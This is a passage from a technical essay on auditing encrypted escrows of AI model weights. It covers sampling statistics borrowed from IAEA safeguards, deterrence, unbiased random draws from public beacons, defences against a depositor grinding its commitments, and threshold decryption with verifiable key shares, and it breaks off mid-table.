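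The size of the deposit makes almost no difference to these numbers. A deposit of 20 million shards with 1% defective also takes 459 openings.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives almost the same figure for cloud storage. A customer who wants to check that a storage company still has a 10,000-block file can ask for proof of 460 random blocks. If the company has corrupted 1% of the blocks, this will catch it with more than 99% probability. (By the exact formula, 448 blocks are enough.) The customer samples so that the company doesn't have to read the whole file off its disks, whereas an escrow auditor samples to limit disclosure, but the arithmetic is the same.

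*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models run on strangers' computers, gives a rule of thumb that the number of shards opened, *n*, should be at least (1/α) × ln(1/δ), where α is the chance that one draw finds a fault and δ is the tolerated chance that every draw misses. This comes to about 3/α for 95% detection and 4.6/α for 99%. If defects are ten times rarer, the auditor has to open ten times as many shards.

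*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), on tampering with compressed language models, includes a short proof of the minimum number of openings. If *D* of *N* units are defective, a random sample of *n* contains *n* × *D*/*N* defective units on average, and the chance of containing at least one cannot exceed that average. A 99% chance therefore takes at least 0.99 × *N*/*D* openings, whatever formula is used to choose the sample size. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million units in that paper's scheme, so to have a 99% chance of finding one altered unit, a verifier would have to check nearly all of them.

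Inspections of AI hardware face the same difficulty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors sample AI chips for traces of training runs that break agreed rules. The largest runs use the most chips, so inspectors can catch them with fewer samples. The paper estimates that for runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, a bureaucracy about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency could do the monitoring.

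### The nuclear inspectors' formula

The IAEA has had its own version of the sampling problem for decades. A plant declares what each of its containers holds, and the inspectors can check only some of them. The *IAEA Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) begins with a goal amount, the quantity of missing material that inspectors must be likely to notice. It assumes that someone stealing this amount would empty as few containers as possible, since every falsified container is another chance to be caught. Dividing the goal amount by the contents of one container gives *D*. The sample size is then

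*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where β is the tolerated chance of missing every defect. In one of the manual's examples, a uranium fuel plant has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 containers, and with β at 5% the inspectors check 470. In another, a plant has 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium each. The goal amount is 8 kg, and the inspectors check 48.

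A sample of *n* items misses any given defective item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If the misses were independent, the sample would miss all *D* defective items with probability (1 − *n*/*N*) raised to the power *D*, and setting this equal to β gives the formula. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing outsourced training, allows sampling in which the misses are independent, because the auditor decides separately and at random whether to check each training step. An escrow could do this too, but the depositor would not know in advance how many shards the auditor would see.

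In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact formula saves at most three samples over the agency's formula in any case relevant to safeguards. The next table compares the two formulas for the reference deposit, with 99% detection throughout.

| Defective shards | Simple formula | Safeguards formula | Exact formula | Plaintext shown (exact) |
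|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (1%) | 459 | 461 | 459 | 0.46 GB |
| 2,000 (0.1%) | 4,603 | 4,600 | 4,598 | 4.6 GB |
| 200 | 46,050 | 45,526 | 45,524 | 46 GB |
| 20 | 460,515 | 411,344 | 411,342 | 411 GB |
| 1 | 9,210,339 | 1,980,000 | 1,980,000 | 1,980 GB |

The simple formula works well in the top rows, but in the last row it gives more openings than there are shards. The safeguards formula is never off by more than two, so it is the better one to write into an agreement.

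Nuclear inspectors derive their *D* from a physical quantity, but an escrow auditor has no reference figure for how many defective shards would make a model useless. The beneficiary has to estimate that number, and the estimate matters more than the choice between 95% and 99%.

The auditor's test is better, though. A container can be partly empty, and the manual's example of a crude check is to tip it and see whether it is about as heavy as it should be. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, deals with partial defects by using increasingly sensitive instruments on increasingly small samples. The auditor doesn't need a series of tests, because a hash check fails whether one weight in the shard is wrong or all 500,000 are.

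### Shard size and the single bad shard

If the depositor had cut the same 2 TB into 400 shards of 5 GB, a 1% defect rate would mean four bad shards. By the exact formula, the auditor would need to open 273 shards for a 99% chance of detection, revealing 68% of the plaintext. With 1 MB shards, the same 20 GB of junk fills 20,000 shards, and the auditor has the same 99% chance of finding it after reading about 3,000 times less data.

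The comparison assumes that the junk is all in one place. If it were scattered in 1 MB pieces, nearly every 5 GB shard would contain some, and opening one shard would probably be enough. But that shard would still expose about eleven times as much plaintext as 459 small shards. A dishonest depositor would also have no reason to scatter the junk.

If only one of the *N* shards is defective, and it is equally likely to be any of them, **the probability of detecting it equals the fraction of shards opened**, *n*/*N*. To be 99% sure of finding it, the auditor must read 99% of the weights. Halving the shard size does not change this, because the auditor must then open twice as many shards to read the same fraction.

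*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for checking that a provider ran a language model correctly. In its example, a verifier who samples three of 161 pieces of the computation has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of catching a single invalid piece. In the reference deposit, 459 openings would find a lone defective shard about once in 4,400 audits, which is a serious gap if one bad shard can ruin the model. Ateniese and colleagues concluded that simple spot checks give no satisfactory guarantee when a server corrupts only a few blocks.

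Repeating the audit does not solve the problem. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the chance of catching a cheat in *k* independent audits as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance in a single audit. With *p* at 1.9%, it would take 160 audits to reach 95%. That may be acceptable for a provider that runs new computations every day, since each audit examines new work, but escrowed weights stay the same, and every audit adds to the plaintext already shown. Ten 459-shard audits detect and reveal about as much as one audit of 4,590 shards. A later audit is still useful for finding damage since the last one.

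### What a clean sample means

If an auditor opens 459 shards and all of them pass, the problem is similar to the one doctors have when a new operation has caused no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that after *n* patients without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. The 3 arises because, at a defect rate of *r*, a clean sample has probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*.

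For 459 openings, 3/*n* is 0.65%, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than about 13,000 of the 2,000,000 shards are defective.

The 95% is the probability that a sample of 459 would reveal a defect if 13,000 shards were defective. It is not the probability that the deposit is sound, and the statement still allows for thousands of defective shards. To calculate the probability that the deposit is sound, the beneficiary also needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each kind of deposit was before the audit.

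Suppose, for example, that before sampling, the beneficiary thinks there is an 80% chance that the deposit is sound, a 15% chance that 1% of it is defective, and a 5% chance that exactly one shard is defective. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a clean sample in that case, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| State of the deposit | Before the audit | Chance of a clean sample | After a clean sample |
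|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 100% | 94% |
| 1% of shards defective | 15% | 1% | 0.2% |
| One shard defective | 5% | 99.98% | 5.9% |

The audit has almost ruled out the large defect. The probability of a single defective shard has gone up slightly, because a clean sample is almost as likely with one defective shard as with none.

A beneficiary can't avoid guessing by treating every value of *D* from 0 to 2,000,000 as equally likely, because that prior also strongly affects the result. With it, the probability that no shard is defective after *n* clean openings is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1), which is 0.023% for 459 openings. A different prior gives 94% for the same clean sample.

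Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain why this happens, using the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. With a uniform prior, the upper 95% bound on the risk is 1.8%. Other priors that statisticians also treat as neutral give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. A uniform prior puts half its weight on risks above 50%, which no doctor would believe about such a drug. The old agent had caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%.

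Beneficiaries may know how the depositor behaved in earlier audits, what it would gain from cheating, and whether outside engineers watched it prepare the deposit. The auditor should therefore report the sample size and the result, and let each beneficiary combine them with its own prior probability that the depositor cheated.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a later calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance.

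Something similar could happen in an escrow if a shard fails and the depositor blames the checking software. An auditor might underestimate the chance of a real defect by assuming the software's highest plausible false-alarm rate in an effort to be cautious.

### Sampling critical tensors separately

A uniform draw is equally likely to pick any shard, although some matter much more than others. Suppose one critical tensor fills 200 shards of the reference deposit. A uniform draw of 459 shards would include 0.05 of them on average, so more than 95% of audits would open none of them and would not detect a tensor made entirely of junk.

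The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the deposit into groups (strata) and samples each separately. If a tensor is entirely junk, opening one of its shards is enough to detect it. If the beneficiary wants a 99% chance of detecting a problem when 20 of the tensor's 200 shards are defective, the safeguards formula gives 42 openings. Adding the 461 openings from the rest of the deposit brings the total to 503. The extra openings reveal only 42 MB more plaintext, but that is about a fifth of a tensor the depositor may particularly want to protect.

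A dishonest depositor gains nothing by spreading its defects over both strata to stay below the threshold in each. The IAEA manual shows this with a uranium plant that has seven strata. The formula gives samples of 470, 475, 3, 15, 8, 15 and 8 containers, each large enough to catch a theft of the full 1,500 kg from that stratum alone. In one scenario, a thief takes 400 kg, 1,000 kg and 100 kg from three different strata, and the inspectors miss these thefts with probabilities of 45%, 14% and 81%. The thief escapes only if they miss all three, and multiplying the probabilities gives 4.9%, just below the intended 5%.

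Similarly, in the reference deposit, if the depositor spoils 10,000 ordinary shards and 10 shards of the critical tensor (half the threshold in each stratum), the auditor misses each set of defects about 10% of the time and misses both about 1% of the time. The rule assumes that harm adds up across strata as kilograms do, but two half-sized defects in a model might do either more or less damage than one full-sized defect.

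The formula also assumes that all the items in a stratum are alike. According to Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, this is generally untrue to some extent in real plants. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* studies an operator who takes all the material from as few items as possible, so that the number of defects depends on how full the containers are. Shards have equal lengths but differ in importance. If a stratum mixes a few vital shards with many minor ones, a depositor that knows the model better than the auditor does can put the defects in the vital ones.

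The auditor therefore needs to know roughly where each tensor lies to define useful strata. The depositor would have to disclose part of the manifest before the draw, which would reveal something about the model's design. If the parties could move the strata's boundaries after the draw, they would argue about which stratum a failed shard belonged to.

The auditor can also choose strata to target a specific kind of fraud. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a system for auditing a provider's training and use of a private model, suggests checking only the input block at each training step if the client fears poisoned data. If the client fears that the provider has swapped the whole model, checking one block from any layer at each step is enough. Because these targeted checks leave the rest of the deposit unexamined, a stratified audit still needs a general sample, which could catch frauds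 the auditor didn't anticipate.

### Deterrence

The audit may not need a 99% detection probability if the depositor has a lot to lose. Suppose the depositor would gain *G* from passing off a bad deposit and lose *L* if caught. With a detection probability of *p*, it gains on average from cheating only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. The audit therefore deters a depositor that reasons this way whenever *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*).

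If the penalty is ten times the gain, the detection probability *p* only has to exceed 9.1% to deter cheating. When 1% of shards are defective, this takes ten openings, compared with 459 for 99% detection.

Cryptographers use the same reasoning. In *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009) describe a method that catches a cheat with probability 1/4 and takes roughly twice the work of a protocol that is secure only if everyone follows the rules. A one-in-four chance is enough to deter cheating when the penalty is more than three times the gain, and here 29 openings would give that chance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* calculates that a client who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching a provider that has tampered with 100 of them. It describes this as a powerful deterrent because one detection would permanently destroy trust in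 the provider.

Deterrence is much weaker against small defects. If a depositor spoils one shard, opening 459 shards has a 0.023% chance of detecting it, so the penalty would have to be over 4,000 times the gain to deter the depositor.

A depositor that already plans to cut the beneficiary off may also care little about penalties such as lost trust and cancelled contracts. If it discounts the tenfold penalty to a tenth of its value, the penalty equals the gain, so the detection probability has to exceed 50%, which takes 69 openings instead of ten. If it ignores the penalty completely, no sample will deter it unless detection is certain.

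The penalty may also fall on the wrong party. A government, not the developer, ordered the June 2026 suspension. If a government secretly told a developer to spoil a deposit, fining the developer might do little to deter the government.

The audit still helps, because it exposes a junk deposit while the parties are still trading and the beneficiary has leverage. The parties can increase the penalty by having the depositor leave a large sum with a third party before the draw, to be forfeited if the deposit proves fraudulent, although a rich state could still accept that loss.

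Heavy penalties may also lead a depositor that discovers an honest mistake to hide it, like the storage companies that conceal lost data. The IAEA manual counts a single defective container as a detection but does not treat it as proof of theft. Inspectors might then check the whole stratum, or let the plant correct its records before another visit. An escrow cannot open every shard, but it can let the depositor submit a corrected deposit and then draw a new sample.

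Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, so the auditor can only detect them. Many are easy to detect because they spoil a large part of the deposit. If a copying job stopped halfway and the second half of the file is unusable, opening seven shards will reveal the damage with 99% probability.

*ReplayAudit* models deterrence separately from detection probabilities, and an escrow agreement should also keep the two separate, because detection probabilities come from counting shards while deterrence depends on guesses about what the depositor wants and fears. A beneficiary whose main worry is a planned break should choose the sample size based on detection alone.

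## Drawing the sample and decrypting it

By audit day, the root is public, the parties have agreed on a sample size, and the custodians hold the ciphertext and their key shares. For the reference deposit, the sample is 459 shards, which gives a 99% chance of detection if 1% of the shards are defective. The parties still have to pick and decrypt those shards in a way that neither the depositor nor the auditor can rig. The figures for the reference deposit are calculated, not measured.

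### Hashing all the ciphertext first

Before anyone decrypts a shard, each custodian hashes its entire copy of the ciphertext. Its software computes each shard's ciphertext commitment from the stored files, combines it with that shard's plaintext commitment from the depositor's list, and builds the tree. If the top hash matches the published root, the custodian has every byte the depositor committed to. This check covers all 2,000,000 shards and reveals no weights.

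Hashing is quick. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports a speed of 400 MiB per second on a laptop, at which 2 TB would take about 80 minutes.

This check detects a transfer that stopped halfway without a single opening. The 459 openings then only have to test whether the ciphertext decrypts to the committed weights and whether the custodians' key shares work. But if the depositor's own copying job stopped halfway before the tree was built, the root commits to the damaged ciphertext, every custodian's copy will match it, and only decryption can expose the damage.

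The auditor shouldn't rely on a custodian's reported result, because the root is public and a lazy custodian could repeat it without doing the hashing. The auditor can run the hashing program on the custodian's machines, or ask for random pieces of ciphertext with their inclusion proofs. Ciphertext samples can be large because they don't reveal the weights. Reading 45,524 shards (46 GB) gives a 99% chance of finding damage that affects only 200 shards.

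### Randomness that neither side controls

If the depositor chose the sample, it would choose good shards. The depositor also needs protection from the auditor. An auditor that knew roughly where each tensor lay could ask for 459 neighbouring shards and read 85% of a single 537 MB matrix. A random draw of the same size would include, on average, about an eighth of one shard from that matrix. NIST, the US standards institute, says that using public randomness in audits stops auditors from biasing the selection, or being accused of it, and stops the audited party from knowing the selection in advance.

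The simplest method is a joint coin flip. The depositor and the auditor each pick a secret number and publish a salted hash of it. Once both hashes are public, the two parties reveal their numbers and combine them. For example, if they add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 97, picks of 41 and 88 give 32. The result is random as long as one party picks at random, because the hashes prevent either party from adjusting its number to the other's.

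The weakness is in the last step, when the parties reveal their numbers. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes how Alice can wait for Bob to reveal his number, work out the result, and, if she doesn't like it, keep her own number secret and blame a crash. A depositor that could do this once and get a new draw would double its chance of escape from 1% to 2%, and with unlimited new draws it would always escape.

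One remedy is to make a party that stays silent forfeit a bond. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomises the order in which participants reveal, so that an attacker can't arrange to go last. Other protocols, such as *RANDGENER* (2023), let the remaining participants recover a withheld value. With only two parties, it is simpler to have the auditor reveal first and the depositor second, and to count the depositor's silence as a failed audit. The auditor then has to reveal before it can know the result, and the depositor gains nothing by withholding.

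A two-party flip still won't convince a beneficiary who suspects that the depositor has bribed the auditor. In that case, the parties can use a public randomness beacon, which publishes random values on a fixed schedule. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a network whose operators jointly produce a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value unless a threshold number of operators collude, and anyone can verify it afterwards.

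According to a draft NIST specification, each output of the NIST beacon contains 512 random bits, a timestamp and a signature, and commits to the randomness in the next output. States that don't want to rely on an American agency's beacon alone can hash its value together with values from other beacons. The advance commitment stops an operator from choosing its value after seeing the others, although the operator could still fail to publish.

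Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, warns that a publicly auditable draw also needs a precisely specified deterministic process. The escrow agreement might say that the parties hash the root with the beacon value to get a seed, then hash the seed with the counters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turn each result into a shard number. The agreement also has to specify what happens when a shard is drawn more than once, since about one audit in twenty would draw some shard twice.

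The draw also has to avoid a small bias. Suppose the hash gave a digit from 0 to 9 and the deposit had four shards, numbered 0 to 3. Taking the remainder after division by 4 would select shards 0 and 1 three times in ten each, but shards 2 and 3 only twice in ten each. Discarding any 8 or 9 and hashing again removes the bias. With a 256-bit hash the bias would be far too small to matter, but removing it takes one line of code and prevents disputes about it.

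The agreement should name the beacon round, too. Karamuk and colleagues sent the same commitment to three servers, each of which used the next beacon value after the commitment arrived. When the first and last arrivals were three seconds apart, the servers disagreed about the round in all 60 trials. Across their experiments, almost every disagreement also changed the sample. When the sender signed a specific round number in advance, no two servers that accepted a commitment disagreed. Escrow doesn't require an immediate draw, so the agreement can specify a round several days after the root becomes public.

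### Why the root alone cannot seed the draw

Deriving the shard numbers from the root itself, without a beacon, would let the depositor compute the draw before it publishes anything. That is a problem even though the root looks random, nobody can change it after publication, and anyone could check the draw.

Suppose 1% of the depositor's shards are defective. The depositor computes the root, derives the 459 shard numbers from it, and sees that some of those shards are defective. It then changes one salt, which gives a new root and a different sample. Each attempt has a 1% chance of missing every defect, so on average **the depositor can defeat an audit with 99% detection after about 100 retries**. Each retry requires re-encrypting one shard and recomputing a few dozen hashes. A laptop could finish all the retries in around a second, and the published root would show no sign of them.

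To prevent retries from succeeding, the chance of a clean sample would have to be so small that no computer could make enough attempts to get one. The usual target is 2⁻¹²⁸. If 1% of the shards are defective, the auditor needs 8,828 openings to bring that chance, 0.99ⁿ for *n* openings, down to the target. That would reveal 8.8 GB of plaintext instead of 0.46 GB. If 0.1% are defective, the auditor would have to sample about 87,000 shards, or more than 4% of the model.

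Filecoin, a network that pays providers to store data, has used both designs for its "proof of replication", which tests whether a provider has really stored its own copy of the data. In the interactive version, as *Non Interactive PoRep* explains, the provider commits to its data, puts down collateral, and waits 150 epochs for a random seed from the blockchain. Filecoin Foundation's *Announcing the Filecoin NV23 Waffle Upgrade* introduced a version in which providers generate the challenges themselves, which removes a step and lowers costs. To compensate, the *NI-PoRep Audit Spec* raises the minimum number of challenges for large sectors from 176 to 2,253, the 12.8-fold increase needed to reduce a cheating provider's chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸.

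The extra challenges require more computation from a Filecoin provider, but they would expose another 8.4 GB of a secret model to the auditor, so the trade makes much less sense for the model's depositor.

Kubuxu, Luca and colleagues sketched a compromise for Filecoin, in which the provider derives a large pool of challenges from its own commitment and the network later picks a few of them at random. The provider can still retry until its pool contains an unusually high share of challenges it can answer, and *Synthetic PoRep Security Analysis* analyzes how large the pool must be to limit this advantage. An escrow can avoid this problem by waiting for a beacon.

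*OVIG*, the protocol for checking outsourced training, derives its sampling seed by hashing together a fixed tag, the root of the final model, the root of the saved training states, and a public random value that becomes available only after both roots are public. This rule is sound because the late random value prevents the committing party from trying different commitments until one gives a favorable sample, and the roots tie the sample to one specific commitment. An escrow can use the same rule with its single root.

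*OVIG* allows the late value to come from either a blockchain's block hash or a beacon. The beacon is safer. Karamuk and colleagues rule out Ethereum's built-in randomness because the participants who propose the last blocks of a period can bias it.

### Secret second roots

A depositor can get around a beacon by registering many roots before the beacon value appears, then showing only the one with a clean sample. If 1% of the deposit is defective, registering 100 roots gives the depositor a 63% chance of at least one clean sample. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues with 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, five secret registrations raise the chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%.

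Hidden attempts weaken deterrence even more. If a single draw has a 10% chance of catching the cheat, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter it. If the cheater can secretly try five draws and use any one that misses the cheat, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

The NoCherry protocol is the closest published match for this part of the audit, although it was designed for private test sets and similar data. The parties agree in advance on a name for the commitment and a set of independent registration servers. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the audit counts only if every required server returns a receipt for the same commitment. One honest server is therefore enough to prevent a second usable root.

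A subtler version of the trick is possible because the depositor learns the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, perhaps before the auditor has looked. If the sample includes a bad shard, the depositor can abandon the root, claim that a server was down, and start again under a new name. The auditor should therefore query the servers directly for the commitments they hold and audit any it finds under the agreed name. This rule is strict, because a genuine server failure can make an honest audit fail. In an escrow, the parties could allow a fresh start after such a failure, provided the public record keeps the abandoned root and the reason it was abandoned.

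### Key shares that anyone can check

The custodians now have to decrypt the sample, so the auditor needs a way to tell good key shares from bad ones. In the earlier example of Shamir sharing, the key was 20 and the custodians' shares were 25, 30 and 35, the heights of a line that rises by 5 at each step. If whoever dealt the shares gave custodian 2 31 instead of 30, by mistake or out of malice, that custodian couldn't tell from the share alone that it was wrong.

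Verifiable secret sharing solves this problem. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes the classic method, due to Feldman. The dealer publishes disguised versions of the two numbers that define the line, its starting height and its slope. A toy version disguises each number by raising 4 to the power of that number and keeping the remainder after division by 83. The starting height, 20, becomes 41, and the slope, 5, becomes 28. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly reverse the disguise.

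Custodian 2 can use the disguised numbers to check its share, which should be the starting height plus twice the slope. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the disguised share should be 41 × 28², which leaves a remainder of 23. Custodian 2 raises 4 to the power of 30 and also gets 23, so its share is correct. An incorrect share of 31 would have given 9.

Feldman's method needs a dealer who knows the key. Pedersen removed the dealer, so the custodians can generate a joint key without trusting the depositor or one another. Each custodian deals shares of its own random secret and adds up the shares it receives. The joint key is the sum of all the secrets, and nobody ever sees it.

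In Feldman's scheme, each custodian checks its own share and has to tell the others that the share is valid. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) explains how to avoid this exchange. The dealer broadcasts the encrypted shares with a zero-knowledge proof that each one matches the public commitments. The proof reveals nothing else about the shares. The auditor can then check all the shares on the day the custodians receive them.

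The audit tests whether a custodian still has its share a year later and whether the device holding it still starts, because nothing described so far shows either.

### Decrypting the drawn shards

The depositor must take no part in the decryption. It may have kept copies of the shard keys, and an audit that relied on those would not test the custodians' shares. The custodians should work from their own storage, with their own software, on machines that cannot reach the depositor's network. The depositor's staff may watch. The rehearsal should include every device and code that a real opening requires, since an additional code caused the failure in Basel.

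Each custodian independently computes the list of shard numbers from the root and the beacon value, and refuses to help decrypt any other shard. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) outlines a petition that stays secret until enough people have signed. Its trustees check the same log and sign a certificate containing a fingerprint of the encrypted records before they combine their key shares. Escrow custodians could likewise sign the list of 459 shard numbers and a hash of the corresponding ciphertexts. They would then discover any difference between their lists before decrypting anything.

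The toy numbers also illustrate threshold decryption. The joint key is 20, and any two of the three custodians can decrypt. All results are remainders after division by 83.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint public key | 4²⁰ | 41 |
| Wrapped key, first part (the depositor's random number is 3) | 4³ | 64 |
| Wrapped key, second part (the shard key is 10) | 10 × 41³ | 61 |
| Custodian 1's partial decryption | 64²⁵ | 78 |
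| Custodian 2's partial decryption | 64³⁰ | 49 |
| Combined result | 78² ÷ 49 | 31 |
| Shard key | 61 ÷ 31 | 10 |

Dividing 61 by 31 here means finding the number that, multiplied by 31, leaves a remainder of 61. That number is 10. The combining step works because twice the first share minus the second is 50 − 30 = 20, which is the joint key. Doubling an exponent squares the value, and subtracting one exponent from another divides the values.

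If custodian 2 sent 50 instead of 49, the auditor would get a wrong shard key and wouldn't know which custodian was responsible. Each partial decryption therefore comes with a proof that the custodian used its real share. Custodian 2 has to show that the same exponent turns 64 into 49 and 4 into custodian 2's public value, 23, without revealing that the exponent is 30.

The custodian picks a random number, say 6, and publishes 4⁶ and 64⁶, which leave 29 and 70. A hash of the public values then determines a challenge, say 2, so the custodian can't choose it. The custodian answers with 6 + 2 × 30 = 66. Anyone can now check that 4⁶⁶ and 29 × 23² both leave 69, and that 64⁶⁶ and 70 × 49² both leave 78. The random 6 hides the share. With numbers of realistic size, a custodian that used the wrong exponent would have practically no chance of passing both checks.

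The auditor combines enough valid partial decryptions to recover the shard key. It should do this inside a sealed machine, a guarded computer that outputs only the agreed result, so that neither the auditor nor any custodian sees the plaintext. The machine checks the key commitment, decrypts the shard, and runs the hash checks described earlier, from the salted plaintext commitment up to the root. The inclusion proofs for all 459 shards total about 300 kB, and the whole check takes seconds.

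Cryptography doesn't stop a quorum of custodians from meeting later and decrypting the rest of the weights. Yakira and colleagues propose an economic defence for systems of this kind. Every participant deposits money. Anyone who reports collusion receives a reward and all the others lose their deposits, so each conspirator does best by reporting the others. This may work for companies, but a state that badly wants the weights might be willing to lose the deposit.

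### One working quorum out of 126

Suppose the escrow has nine custodians, any five of whom can decrypt. They can form 126 different quorums, but if one quorum decrypts the whole sample, the audit tests only that quorum. If the other four custodians had all lost their shares, the audit would still pass, but losing one more share would make the deposit unreadable.

The auditor should therefore ask all nine custodians for partial decryptions. Each one carries its own proof, so the auditor can check them separately instead of trying every combination. This relies on any sufficiently large group of shares that pass the check recovering the same secret, which *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025) proves for its own general construction. If all nine partial decryptions are valid, then all 126 quorums would recover the same secret.

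This doesn't show the auditor any more of the model, since all nine lead to the same shard keys. For 459 shards, the 4,131 partial decryptions and their proofs would total less than half a megabyte with elliptic curves.

A custodian with a working share may still be unable to use it when the deposit must be opened. The auditor should count how many of the nine custodians answer to the same government. If five or more do, an order like the one of June 2026 could leave too few custodians to open the deposit, even though every share passed.

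### Who is at fault

Yakira and colleagues divide a complaint procedure into detection, proof, arbitration and a penalty. Most failures in a decryption audit fit this pattern well because the ciphertext, the partial decryptions and their proofs remain on record, and an arbitrator can repeat the checks. The table assumes nine custodians and a quorum of five.

| What happens | Who is at fault | What follows |
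|---|---|---|
| A custodian's ciphertext does not match its commitment | The custodian, if it had confirmed a good copy on arrival; otherwise unclear | It gets a fresh copy from another custodian; if no copy matches, the audit fails |
| A partial decryption fails its proof | That custodian | The auditor uses the others and reports the bad share |
| A partial decryption is missing | That custodian | As above, if at least five valid ones remain |
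| Fewer than five valid partial decryptions arrive | The custodians that failed or refused | The audit fails, because nobody can open the deposit |
| The recovered key fails the key-commitment or tag check | The depositor | The shard is defective and the audit fails |
| The decrypted shard does not match its plaintext commitment | The depositor | The shard is defective and the audit fails |
| The depositor blocks the opening of a drawn shard | The depositor | The shard counts as defective and the audit fails |
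| The auditor asks for a shard outside the sample | The auditor | The custodians refuse, and the result stands |

When a plaintext doesn't match, the custodians' proofs rule out a bad key share as the cause, which completes the case against the depositor. The auditor should still rerun the check with independently written software before announcing a failure.

Honest depositors face less risk of a false alarm than honest providers do under *OVIG*, because a hash comes out the same on every machine. An escrow therefore needs neither a tolerance for small discrepancies nor a majority vote among verifiers. *OVIG* takes such a vote, and it has to tolerate discrepancies because its verifiers repeat part of a training run and different chips give slightly different results. It allows for a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

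A missing share is harder to interpret than a bad one. The custodian may have lost it, or may be refusing under orders and prefer not to say so. The auditor can report how many working shares remain without knowing the reason. Publishing which shares have arrived helps. According to heise online's *WTF*, the IACR's election page showed which trustees had delivered their keys, so everyone could see that one was missing.

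### Why a refusal counts as a failure

A depositor that can object to opening shards after seeing the draw can object to exactly the ones that would reveal cheating. Its objection may still be understandable, for instance if the draw includes the part of the model it most wants to protect.

If 1% of the deposit is defective, a sample of 459 shards contains between four and five bad ones on average. A depositor that could withdraw all of them and have the auditor draw replacements would pass every time. Even if the agreement let the depositor withhold only five shards without explanation, the defective deposit would pass about 69% of the time instead of 1%.

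Karamuk and colleagues therefore count any selected item that the data holder doesn't reveal as a failure. They point out that financial auditing standards do the same when an auditor cannot examine a selected item. The rule also applies when the data holder committed to an item that never existed.

If some shards are too sensitive to open, the depositor should list them before the draw. The parties can then treat them as a separate group, and the auditor can tell the beneficiaries how many shards it was not allowed to test. A beneficiary may accept a list of 200 shards but should be suspicious of a list that covers half the model.

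Refusals by custodians need a different rule. The auditor should record each one as a missing share, whatever the excuse, because a custodian that refuses to help with a rehearsal may also refuse in a crisis. The escrow is meant partly to tolerate refusals, and it can still be opened if up to four of the nine custodians refuse.

### When to decrypt again

Every new sample reveals more of the model, while rehashing the ciphertext reveals nothing. Custodians can rehash every few months to catch failing disks.

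Custodians can test their key shares just as often, because a partial decryption doesn't have to involve a shard. Each custodian can apply its share to a number derived from a fresh beacon value and supply the usual proof. The auditor shouldn't provide the number, because an auditor could disguise the wrapped key of an undrawn shard as a test number and recover that shard's key from the partial decryptions.

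If the ciphertext and the shares pass these checks, a shard that decrypted correctly in January will decrypt correctly in July. Opening another 459 shards would improve the chance of finding an old defect, but it would not show whether the checks had missed recent damage.

The parties need a new decryption audit when the depositor replaces the weights, encrypts them again, or wraps the shard keys under a different joint public key. Each of these changes produces a new root and gives the depositor another chance to make a mistake or cheat. A change of custodians doesn't require a new audit if the old custodians pass on new shares of the same joint key, because the wrapped keys stay the same. In that case, testing the new shares is enough.

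New decryption software is an intermediate case. The custodians can test it on shards from the first sample, which reveals nothing new to the auditor. The test shows whether the software works, but it provides no evidence about the unopened shards, because the depositor knows which shards the custodians will test.

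## What the opened plaintext gives away

If the sealed machine works as intended, it reports a pass or a fail for each of the 459 sampled shards and nobody sees the weights. But the depositor should assume that the party it trusts least will obtain every opened shard, because the machine could leak, or a beneficiary that distrusts the machine could insist on reading the shards itself. As before, the figures for the reference deposit are calculated, not measured.

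### How the total grows

One audit opens 459 MB of the 2 TB, or 0.023% of the weights. An escrow rarely needs a fresh decryption, but a cautious beneficiary might ask for one every month. The table shows the total opened by monthly audits, counting the few repeated shards only once.

| Who draws samples | Different shards opened | Share of the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, once | 459 | 0.023% |
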